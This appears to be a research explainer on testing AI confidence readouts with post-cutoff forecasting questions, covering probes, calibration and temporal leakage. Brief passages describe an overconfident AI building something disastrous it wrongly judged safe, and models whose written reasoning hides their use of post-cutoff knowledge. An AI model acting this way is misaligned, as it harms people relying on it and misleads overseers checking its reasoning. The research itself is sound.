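# Testing AI Confidence Readouts on Questions Resolved After Training

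## What a confidence readout is and why it needs questions with known answers

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary comes next. It writes by choosing one token after another. As it processes text, each layer of the network produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Ordinary users don't see these, but anyone with a copy of the network can record them. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text (pretraining), then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions (post-training). The training cutoff is the latest date the training data is supposed to cover.

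A confidence readout is any number that people take as a model's confidence in an answer. A good readout would help a user decide which answers to accept and which to check. But a model will return a number for any question, even one it always gets wrong, so the readout needs testing before anyone relies on it. The basic test is to collect many questions with known answers and see whether high readouts go with right answers, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing the questions.

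### Kinds of readout

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Stated confidence is the probability that the model writes in its answer, such as "80%". Some experimenters offer a scale of phrases instead. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and converted them to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1.

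Token probabilities provide a confidence readout without asking the model to state its confidence. In a multiple-choice question, the answer is one letter, and the readout is the probability the model gives that letter. For longer answers, a common method, used by Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, is to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens. The product shrinks as the answer gets longer and also depends on wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but have separate probabilities, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A second prompt avoids the problem. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) asks the model whether it can answer the question correctly and uses the probability of "Yes" as the readout.

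A confidence readout can measure how often a model's repeated answers agree in meaning, even if their wording differs. Nakkiran and colleagues put each question to a model 50 times with random sampling switched on, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the readout is 70%. This method takes 50 times as much computing as generating a single answer.

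The remaining kind bypasses the model's words altogether. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a frozen model, here to predict whether an answer is correct. The commonest form, which *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses, is linear:

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, often several thousand numbers long. The list w holds one weight for each activation, and w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The number b shifts that total up or down. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts w·x + b to a number p between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the answer is correct. Training sets w and b and does not change the language model.

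*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) builds a probe's training data by recording the model's activations at the last token of each question, before the model answers, and then marking the answer 1 or 0 against a reference. The probe's w is the average activation for questions answered correctly minus the average for the rest. Other researchers record activations later, or average them over the whole text. Every version of the probe has to learn from marked answers, whereas the other readouts need marked answers only when someone checks those readouts.

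### Calibration and discrimination

A readout can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever scale it uses.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. A readout that gives 60% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help identify the four wrong answers. Another readout gives 99% to each right answer and 90% to each wrong one. It ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but it is poorly calibrated because all the answers it rated at 90% are wrong.

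The second readout is easier to repair. A researcher can use some marked examples to rescale its numbers until they match the observed frequencies, which is called recalibration. Rescaling keeps the order of the answers, so it doesn't change discrimination, as Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) note in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. Rescaling can't help the first readout, which doesn't rank the answers. The marked examples must also resemble the questions on which people will use the readout.

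In practice, training can also improve one of these properties while worsening the other. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a supervised training step called CalibSFT reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 47 percentage points to 25 on questions unlike those in its training set. But the chance that a right answer got a higher readout than a wrong one also fell, from 66% to 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

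### Why stated confidence often goes wrong

Models tend to state more confidence than their accuracy supports. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five leading models of late 2025 on 300 yes/no questions from the prediction market Kalshi and instructed them to be calibrated. Across the models, average confidence ranged from 74% to 82%, and accuracy from 64% to 69%.

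Nel's more striking result, that GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning was by far the worst calibrated, deserves less weight. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 50% only once in 300 questions, although its accuracy scores imply that most of its answers were "no". Apparently it was giving its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, so the scoring counted a confident "no" as a confident "yes". Anyone who collects stated confidence has to check which outcome the probability refers to.

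Part of the overconfidence depends on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open models a question with a candidate answer, putting the identical answer in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's. On average, the models gave the answer a confidence 18 percentage points higher when it was in their own turn.

Much of the rest seems to arise in post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining alone should leave a model well calibrated. Pretraining penalises the network more heavily the less probability it gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose that, on questions where 70% of a model's sampled answers agree, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. The network could then reduce its penalty simply by lowering the probability of the majority answer in all such cases. Pretraining looks for changes that reduce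 the penalty, so it should already have found one this simple. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such change would reduce the penalty further. They assume that pretraining does find these simple changes, and have only partial proofs of this.

The argument also requires that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. Long reasoning breaks this condition because the final answer depends on steps the model has not yet written. In the paper's experiments, pretrained models gave well-calibrated agreement scores when they answered immediately, but were underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned first.

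Reinforcement learning removes the other support. In its common form for reasoning models, training pays a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As Sarfati and colleagues observe, such a reward does not distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess. Ma and colleagues make the point formally. For a question x, the expected reward is the total probability that the model gives to correct responses:

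J = Σ π(y | x), summed over all correct responses y

J does not reward keeping some probability on alternatives. Ma and colleagues conclude that, unless the training also rewards variety, any optimal solution puts all the probability on a single correct response. That is slightly too strong, because any spread over correct responses scores equally well, so the training allows this collapse without requiring it. Such certainty would be justified on the training question itself, but it does harm on new questions. The network's output changes smoothly as the question changes, so near-certainty carries over to similar questions, even though a small change in wording can make a right answer wrong.

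Their experiment fits this account. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on mathematics problems with a reward based only on correctness, then tested it on a 2024 competition exam. Average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only the cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Most of the overconfidence was therefore present before this training, in a model that had already been post-trained.

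Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared pretrained and post-trained versions of six models. Post-training raised accuracy on a multiple-choice exam by 3.7 percentage points and widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13 points. Post-training mixes several methods, so this does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues come closer to doing so by comparing three versions of one Mistral model. The pretrained version and a version further trained on example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. Training on such pairs, like reinforcement learning, does not penalise misplaced confidence.

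Ma and colleagues reduced this damage by giving separate rewards to the reasoning and to the stated confidence that follows it. This cut Qwen3-8B's average gap on five mathematics benchmarks from 0.435 to 0.128, with accuracy as high as under the ordinary reward. Probes are attractive partly because few users can retrain a model. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) summarises research finding that activations carry a signal of uncertainty that does not show up in the confidence the model writes.

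### Why the answers should come after the cutoff

Most tests of probes use trivia or exam questions whose answers were online long before the model was trained. A probe can do well on these by detecting whether the model is recalling something rather than whether it is right.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked models to complete factual statements and sorted the wrong answers into two groups. Some were plausible guesses, made without relevant knowledge and only weakly tied to the person or thing in the question. Others came from a strong but misleading association, as when a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". In the Llama model they tested, internal processing for the association errors looked much like processing for correct answers. Detection methods ranked correct answers above the guesses 86% to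 93% of the time, but above the association errors only 48% to 69% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

About five in six of that model's errors were guesses, so a probe trained on the whole mixture can score fairly well by detecting unfamiliar subjects and still fail on the errors that resemble knowledge. The probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia showed a related limit. They also worked on questions about cities and birth years, but performed near chance on school mathematics problems, which take more than recalling a fact to answer.

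Open research questions have the opposite problem. No model can have memorised their answers, but nobody can mark the model's replies either. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike asked for real-world test tasks that are too hard for people to judge directly but still have some ground truth, though real-world tasks that hard tend to lack it.

Questions that resolve after the training cutoff can meet all three. "Will this bill pass by June?" is a real and difficult question when someone asks it, and by July anybody can look up the answer. The same is true of a scientific claim that a later experiment settles. The label does not depend on a grader's opinion, and the model cannot have memorised an outcome that did not exist when its training data ended. Nel gives these two reasons for building a test from prediction-market questions, and keeps only questions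 that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest cutoff among the models tested.

Memorisation seems to affect results on questions about events before the training cutoff. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), four Claude models did no worse on heavily traded markets than on obscure ones when the events predated the cutoff, but worse when the events came after it. The overall difference between the two periods was small, so the effect is mainly on prominent events.

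The drawback of using questions resolved after training is that a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. A model either knows the answer to a trivia question or doesn't, but nobody knows the outcome of an event before it happens. A forecaster who gives 70% and turns out wrong may have judged the evidence perfectly, so the test needs many outcomes.

Much of the interest in these tests comes from people considering whether to rely on AI for AI safety research, where mistakes may be hard to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that automated safety research must end in a calibrated estimate of whether the next system is safe, and that producing this estimate involves tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. In *Training AI to do alignment research*, Josh Clymer suggests withholding all training data from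 after 2020, then checking whether the resulting AI makes superhuman forecasts and rediscovers key results. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* also calls for AIs to be calibrated across many domains before people hand such work to them. On the forum LessWrong, Tim Hua considers overconfidence in early powerful AIs a neglected danger, because an AI with no bad intentions could still build something disastrous that it wrongly judged safe. One reader replied that any AI capable enough to be dangerous would notice and correct its overconfidence, and another answered that it might notice but be unable to fix the problem without losing other abilities. Hua thinks forecasting is a reasonable benchmark, but worries that an AI could forecast well and still be badly calibrated about its own work.

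## How the test is run, step by step

To test confidence readouts on post-cutoff questions, researchers choose a model, write questions, and record the model's answers along with every readout. They change nothing until the outcomes are known, then mark the answers and compare the readouts. Each step can be illustrated with a real question from OpenForesight, a public set of forecasting questions generated from news articles (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*). London police had charged a member of an Irish rap group with a terrorism offence, and the model had to name the court where his first hearing would take place.

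### Choosing the model and writing the questions

Researchers first need a fixed version of the model and the latest date its training data could include. Developers don't always publish that date. Qwen3, the family of open models that Chandak and colleagues started from, has no official training cutoff, and the models gave inconsistent dates when asked, most often October 2023 or June 2024. Chandak and colleagues therefore used the models' release date, April 2025, which is a safe limit because a finished model can't learn about later events. They tested on events from May to August 2025.

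A later training cutoff leaves fewer questions to test a model on. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) used resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It had 401 yes/no questions for GPT-2, whose cutoff was December 2017, but only 145 for OLMo-2, whose cutoff was December 2023.

Each question needs resolution criteria, set in advance, for what will count as the answer. In OpenForesight these are a source of truth, a date and an answer format. For the court question, the source was official court documents or venue listings on the day, the date was 18 June 2025, and the answer had to be the court's official name. Chandak and colleagues preferred short answers to yes/no questions because a model that reasons badly still gets about half of yes/no questions right.

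The researchers automated most of the question writing. One language model drafted three questions from each of about 248,000 articles. A second model threw out drafts that the article didn't clearly settle and kept the best one per article. Over 40% of the questions it kept contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this, so the second model rewrote or dropped them. About 52,000 questions remained after all the filters. For the separate test set, the researchers also used a model with web search to find the earliest date when each question resolved, then checked the remaining questions by hand, which left 302.

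### Recording and freezing the readouts

The model then answers each question and states its confidence. Sarfati and colleagues, who tested probes on OpenForesight, also told the model how they would score it. Their rule is the same, apart from a constant, as the one Chandak and colleagues used. If the model states confidence q, its score is:

S = 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer

S = −q² for a wrong answer

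Suppose the answer has a true chance c of being right. The expected score is then c(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − c)q², which simplifies to 2cq − q². This is highest when the stated confidence q equals c, where it equals c². The best strategy for a model is therefore to give the answer it considers most likely and state its actual estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Telling a model the scoring rule does not ensure that it follows this strategy, which is one reason to run the test.

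Sarfati and colleagues collected ten responses to each of the 302 test questions because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Researchers record the activations used as the probe's input at a chosen layer and over a chosen stretch of the text. They can do this after collecting the responses, since running the saved text through the unchanged model reproduces the same activations. In some of their experiments, Sarfati and colleagues cut the text off before the final answer to keep it out of the probe's input.

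Suppose two responses to the court question gave the readings below. The readings are invented, but the labels follow from the real outcome.

| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Answer (invented) | Westminster Magistrates' Court | Dublin District Court |
| Stated confidence (invented) | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Probe readout (invented) | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Label after 18 June 2025 | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) |
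| Squared error, stated confidence | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Squared error, probe | 0.09 | 0.12 |

As well as the answers, researchers should freeze the probe's weights, layer, position in the text and any recalibration before they look at any test outcomes. Otherwise they can try many probes and report one that scored best by chance. Sarfati and colleagues tried 756 combinations of three designs, 36 layers and seven positions. For two of their models, they chose among the probes using separate validation questions. For their main model, they justify the choice with a grid of scores on the test questions, so the chosen probe's score may be slightly inflated. The effect is probably small, because neighbouring layers scored much the same.

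### Waiting, labelling and scoring

Mouriquand reported in *Kneecap rapper Liam Óg Ó hAnnaidh bailed over terror charge in London* (2025) that Ó hAnnaidh, the rapper in the question, appeared at Westminster Magistrates' Court on 18 June. The first response therefore gets the label 1 and the second gets 0.

Grading is harder when a right answer can take several forms, such as "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation", so researchers usually have another language model do it. Chandak and colleagues compared two such models, which agreed on about 97% of answers, and a manual check found both right at least 95% of the time. A few grades in every hundred may therefore be wrong, so even a perfect readout would appear to make some errors.

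Researchers who score questions as they resolve will collect too many that end in "yes", because a question such as "Will X happen by the end of 2027?" can resolve early only if X happens. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, avoided this by testing only on questions that were originally due to close by the time they built the test set.

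The usual summary of the squared errors is their average, called the Brier score, where lower is better. In the invented example, it's 0.29 for stated confidence and 0.11 for the probe. Stated confidence had a smaller error on the right answer, but its error from being 75% sure of Dublin far outweighed that advantage. Two responses are too few to show which readout is better. A real comparison uses hundreds of questions and scores every readout on the same responses, measuring calibration and discrimination as well as the Brier score.

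To estimate how much their results might be due to chance, Sarfati and colleagues drew whole questions at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the scores for each selection. Ten responses to one question are not independent evidence, because they all depend on the same event. Drawing individual responses instead would have made the results look more certain than they were.

### The chance of an event and the chance of being right

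A forecasting readout can estimate the probability that an event will happen, with a label of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It can instead estimate the probability that the model's own answer is correct, with a label of 1 if the answer matches the outcome.

Suppose the court question had been "Will the first hearing take place at Westminster Magistrates' Court?" and the model had given a 20% chance. The hearing did take place there, so the event label is 1. But a 20% chance amounts to answering "no" with 80% confidence, and that answer was wrong, so its correctness label is 0. The squared error is 0.64 with either label, since (0.2 − 1)² = (0.8 − 0)². Calibration and discrimination can differ, because event labels are used to rank events by the probability the model gave them, while correctness labels are used to rank answers by the model's confidence.

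The choice of label also changes the mix of 0s and 1s. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) used 500 yes/no questions from forecasting sites, of which 15% resolved "yes". A model that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time. A probe's training labels would then be mostly 0s if they recorded whether each event happened, but mostly 1s if they recorded whether the model was right. Researchers who confuse the two can mistake a good forecaster for a terrible one, as apparently happened with GPT-5.2 in Nel's test.

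With open-ended questions, the model can give any answer, so there is no single event to assign a probability to. Confidence refers only to the answer the model gave, and two responses to the same question can get different labels, as in the table. Sarfati and colleagues trained their probes on this kind of label, while Turtel and colleagues trained a model to state event probabilities.

Low confidence can also come from uncertainty about the event itself or from uncertainty about its probability. A perfect model could be certain of its answer to every mathematics problem, but even a perfect forecaster would have to give some events a 60% chance, because nothing yet settles them. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They trained a small model to predict a range of plausible probabilities for each event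 as a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both average 0.6, but the second is spread much more widely.

One yes/no outcome can't show which curve is better, because both gave "yes" a 60% chance. So Dai and colleagues also trained on how much human forecasters disagreed or, for Polymarket questions, how much the market price moved. The spread of the resulting curves predicted forecasting errors more reliably than stated confidence did.

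Human forecasts can't simply replace outcomes, though. Yuan and colleagues scored each model's confidence against a target they calculated from the final Metaculus forecast:

target = σ((ln P − ln 0.5) / ln 2)

Here P is the probability that the human forecasters gave to the outcome that occurred, and σ is the sigmoid function. If the forecasters were certain and right, P is 1 and the target is σ(1), or about 0.73. A model that was also certain and right would lose points for overconfidence, so these scores are hard to interpret as a measure of calibration.

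### The order of dates

A test of stated confidence only needs questions that were resolved after the model's training cutoff. A probe is also trained on questions of its own, so the model's cutoff should come first, then the resolution of the probe's training questions, and then the resolution of its test questions.

If the training questions resolved before the cutoff, the model may remember some of the outcomes, and the probe may learn to detect whether the model remembers them. That won't help on test questions whose outcomes the model has never seen, so the probe will probably be worse, but its test score won't be inflated. Sarfati and colleagues' main model has this weakness because its developer, Eternis, had already trained it on the OpenForesight questions later used to train the probes.

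If the training questions resolved after the test questions, the probe's score can be too high. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training on who won an election and then asking who will win the primaries. Anyone who knows the winner of the election can work out who won that party's primary.

A probe can learn outcomes from its training questions in a similar way. Suppose one of those questions was where Ó hAnnaidh's 20 August hearing would take place, and the right answer was again Westminster Magistrates' Court. Training would adjust the probe's weights to give high readouts to activations associated with this rapper and this court. The probe would then rate the same answer highly for the June hearing, whether or not the activations reflected the model's confidence.

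This problem predates forecasting with language models. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) found over 100 articles about one trade agreement published within two days, and warned that a model that remembered one could label many of the others. The paper's classifiers may not have memorised events this way, but its authors expected that more powerful models might.

Splitting questions by date prevents most of this, but the choice of date matters. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained on forecasts made up to 30 January 2025 and tested on forecasts made from 1 February. Some of its questions took weeks to resolve, so a training question from late January could have resolved in mid-February, after the first test forecasts. Turtel and colleagues were stricter and required every test forecast to come after the last training question resolved. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better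 Predict the Future* (2025) left a further gap of ten days. It also trained a control model on the same news articles with randomised outcomes, so any improvement that came only from reading the news would appear in the control too.

The answer to a question may become public before the question's resolution date. RTÉ's *UK police charge Kneecap's 'Mo Chara' with terrorism offence* named the court on 21 May 2025, four weeks before the hearing. Chandak and colleagues gave their models no articles from the last month before a question resolved, which in this case excluded everything after 18 May, including the announcement. But the question describes the rapper as already charged, and anyone who knew that could have looked up the venue, so it tests what a model can infer without the news and hardly tests foresight.

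### Live tests and backtests

In a live test, researchers ask the model about events that haven't happened yet, then wait for the outcomes. The outcomes can't leak to the model because nobody knows them when the questions are asked. Paleka and colleagues consider this the gold standard, but it can take months or years. Testing a probe takes longer, because researchers have to wait for the training questions to resolve before they ask the test questions. If each set takes three months, the results arrive at least six months after the cutoff, by which time developers may have replaced the model.

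In a backtest, the events have already happened and the model answers as if they hadn't. Researchers can score the answers at once and repeat the test on several models. In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) collected 24,300 predictions this way, by running 27 model configurations three times each on 300 resolved questions. They accept a question for a model only if:

model cutoff ≤ forecast date < resolution date

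A question outside these limits doesn't count as a failed forecast, which keeps the comparison fair between models with different training cutoffs. The forecast date also limits what the models can find through web search. Live questions are hard to reuse because later models' training data may include the outcomes, and the search results will have changed.

The outcomes in a backtest are already known, so they may reach the model through its training data or search results. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used models whose stated training cutoffs fell before its forecast dates in October and November 2025, and added four layers of leak protection to their searches. It still warns that advertised cutoffs and date filters don't guarantee that nothing leaked. The paper also got 791 outcomes from 400 questions, because some questions required forecasts of a data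 series at 7, 30 and 90 days.

Researchers could train a probe on backtested questions and save the live questions for the test, which would cut the wait roughly in half. Leaked outcomes in the training questions mostly make the probe worse, while leaked outcomes in the test questions make it look better than it is.

### Statements the model could not know

An earlier paper, *Does It Know?* (2023), used the training cutoff to test whether a probe could recognise uncertainty. It introduced Temporally Measured Events (TYMES), a dataset of dated statements, both true and falsified, from several years of news articles. Researchers can select the statements about events after a model's cutoff, which the model can't have learned.

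The project developed this test for a probe called UCCS, which sorts statements into true, false and uncertain. UCCS extends Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a probe without labelled answers. CCS pairs each statement with its negation and looks for weights that make their probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy that rule by giving everything 50%, so CCS also penalises probabilities near 50%. This pushes the probe towards true or false even when the model has no basis for either. UCCS adds the "uncertain" class, and its predictions became more accurate when the researchers excluded the statements it put there.

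The desired result for a post-cutoff statement is "uncertain", whether or not the statement is true, because the model's training data can't have included the outcome. But some later events are easy to predict. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which also studies three-class probes, handles this with a threshold. It counts a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge makes it probable enough, and as neither true nor false if there's too little support for both the statement and its negation. By that definition, a statement about a post-cutoff event isn't always uncertain.

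On the court question, a model could reasonably be quite sure of the answer if it knew that terrorism cases in England usually start at Westminster Magistrates' Court and guessed that the case was in London. A test that treated "uncertain" as the correct readout for every later event would count that confidence as a mistake. A probe could also do well on such a test by detecting unfamiliar names or recent dates. That shortcut is much less useful on forecasting questions, because they are all about events after the cutoff, and the probe still has to give the right answers higher readouts than the wrong ones.

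## Checking that the model could not already know the outcome

A backtest measures forecasting only if no information about the outcome has reached the model. Temporal leakage makes more of the model's answers right and usually makes the model more confident. A confidence readout can then look trustworthy because the model has already been exposed to the outcome. Outcomes can leak through the training data, search results, and the way researchers choose and word the questions.

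### Training data that runs past the stated cutoff

Developers publish a training cutoff to warn users when answers may be out of date. Paleka and colleagues point out that testers can't rely on this date to rule out newer information in a model. The date may cover only pretraining, and post-training data can bring in newer facts. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before each conversation, can also bring them in. The one for the Claude website reportedly mentioned the January 2025 presidential inauguration, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

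Paleka and colleagues also tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023. When they asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt that put the cutoff in November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The meeting was not announced until 8 November, but newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October, so the model could have guessed the day and this is not confirmed leakage.

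Later measurements are more systematic. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about financial facts that became public that month. They looked for the month when a model's accuracy reaches a lower level and stays there. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 April for GPT-6 Astra, but both models reached the lower level only in June. The estimate for Sol is less certain, and was mostly between March and June when the researchers resampled the questions. Some developers publish two dates, and the later one is the one that matters for leakage. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of its training data.

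Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't help much. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events. Grok-4's stated cutoff was November 2023, but its accuracy didn't drop until late 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped at two event dates, February 2023 and December 2024, perhaps because its developer added a smaller amount of newer text after the main training.

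Asking a model about the outcome can also mislead. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model may refuse to discuss events after its declared cutoff even if it has read about them. *ViAdminShift* (2026) found a related problem with questions about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. Models that knew about the reform mostly answered using the old administrative divisions unless the question named the reform, so without that cue they would have seemed unaware of it.

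### Search results from the future

Many forecasting systems search the web, and researchers running a backtest usually restrict the search to pages dated before the forecast. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, the researchers set Google's date filter to the day the question opened, fetched about 100 pages, and had a language model grade how much each page revealed about the outcome.

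For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. For 71%, at least one page contained a major leak, either the answer or strong evidence for it. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 55% and 81%. These figures are approximate because the grades matched human grades exactly only 76% of the time, though most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

Pages leaked later information for several reasons. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 was still being updated in 2023. A 2016 article had a "related articles" box that mentioned a December 2023 launch. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. For example, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war shows that there was none by 2024.

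El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on 93 yes/no questions from 2025 for which at least one page revealed the answer. With only clean pages, the open model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. With the pages containing major leaks, it scored 0.108. The improvement on a whole question set would be smaller, because many questions had no such page.

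Deleting the leaking pages solves only part of the problem, because today's search engine also chooses which old pages to show. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. Deleting pages can also introduce bias. If a page originally suggested the wrong outcome and was later corrected, a filter removes it and the forecaster never sees the misleading evidence.

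### Questions that give themselves away

A question's presence in the test can reveal its answer. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If that question appears in a backtest run in 2025, the answer must be "no", because the test includes only resolved questions and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model that knows when the test is taking place can work this out without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues were trivial once one knew they had resolved in time to be included.

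Questions written after the event have a different bias. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so questions based on them tend to be about things that happened. One question in a dataset that Hui Dai, Ryan Teehan and Mengye Ren generated from daily news is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, and the detail alone suggests that the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are overly specific in this way, though they call this judgement subjective.

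They also ran a more objective check by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer the questions with no access to news. It can't have learned the outcomes and is too weak to do much reasoning about the future, so any success must come mainly from the wording. It got over 80% of the yes/no questions right, where guessing would get 50%. On questions that people had written in advance, it got 55% on Metaculus and 59% on Manifold, another forecasting site. Rebuilding the news dataset with a newer model and better prompts helped, but DeBERTa still got 55% on questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%.

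OpenForesight also draws its questions from news articles. Its short-answer format removes the bias towards "yes", but some hints remain. For example, a question about which court will hold a hearing reveals that a hearing will take place.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

If a model could set aside everything it learned after a given date, researchers could test it on the many questions resolved before its training cutoff. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether instructing a model to do this works. They gave nine models about 477 yes/no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Roughly 200 had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, so all nine could have learned the outcomes. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff, so none could have.

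Each model answered each question three times under each of four conditions: with or without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and with or without a request to reason step by step. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on the older and newer questions.

Without the instruction, the models had much better Brier scores on the older questions, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap. The share closed ranged from 33% on politics and geopolitics to 91% on business questions. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

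Asking the models to reason step by step changed little once they had the instruction. The three models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length had a larger remaining gap than the other six, at 0.086 versus 0.064 when they answered directly and 0.097 versus 0.067 when they reasoned first. Yet their written reasoning appeared to follow the instruction most closely, with no reference to later events in 98.8% of cases. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check for leakage.

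Li and colleagues checked whether the newer questions were simply harder by scoring the forecasts that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks after each question opened. Those forecasts had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a much smaller difference than the models showed. The models' errors also rose at different dates. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covers that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions whose outcomes neither model could know, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

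The authors' explanation is that an instruction changes what a model writes but not what its network has stored. Some failures were obvious. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited the ratifications by Turkey and Hungary, despite the instruction. The experiment covered only prompts and yes/no questions, so it leaves open whether removing the knowledge from the network itself would work better. But *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found the same failure on other tasks, including stock prices, the dates of disasters and lists of scientific papers.

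### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff isn't enough

Researchers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier ones, they suspect that it memorized them. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) showed that this check can miss leakage and can also flag leakage that isn't there.

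They tested five leading models on yes/no questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. For each model, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated training cutoff, then compared the earlier half with the later half. They scored each model by its improvement over the human crowd's Brier score. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, a pattern the usual check would flag as leakage. If the stated cutoffs are right, though, no outcome was in the training data.

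Zhang and Stadie attribute the pattern to recency. A model knows more about the world close to its cutoff, so it can forecast the following weeks better than the following year without having seen any outcomes. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and so the shortest span of questions. When the researchers restricted all five models to that span, none of the gaps was significant, and GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

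They take this second result as support for the stated cutoffs, but the support is weak for the older models. The shared span begins 17 months after GPT-5's stated cutoff. If GPT-5's training data had extended a few months past that date, the affected questions would have come before the shared span, and GPT-5's gap would have disappeared in the same way.

The mathematical argument doesn't depend on those dates. For questions from before the cutoff, let m be the average error in the backtest, m₀ the error the model would have made using only legitimate knowledge, and L the amount by which leakage reduced it:

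m = m₀ − L

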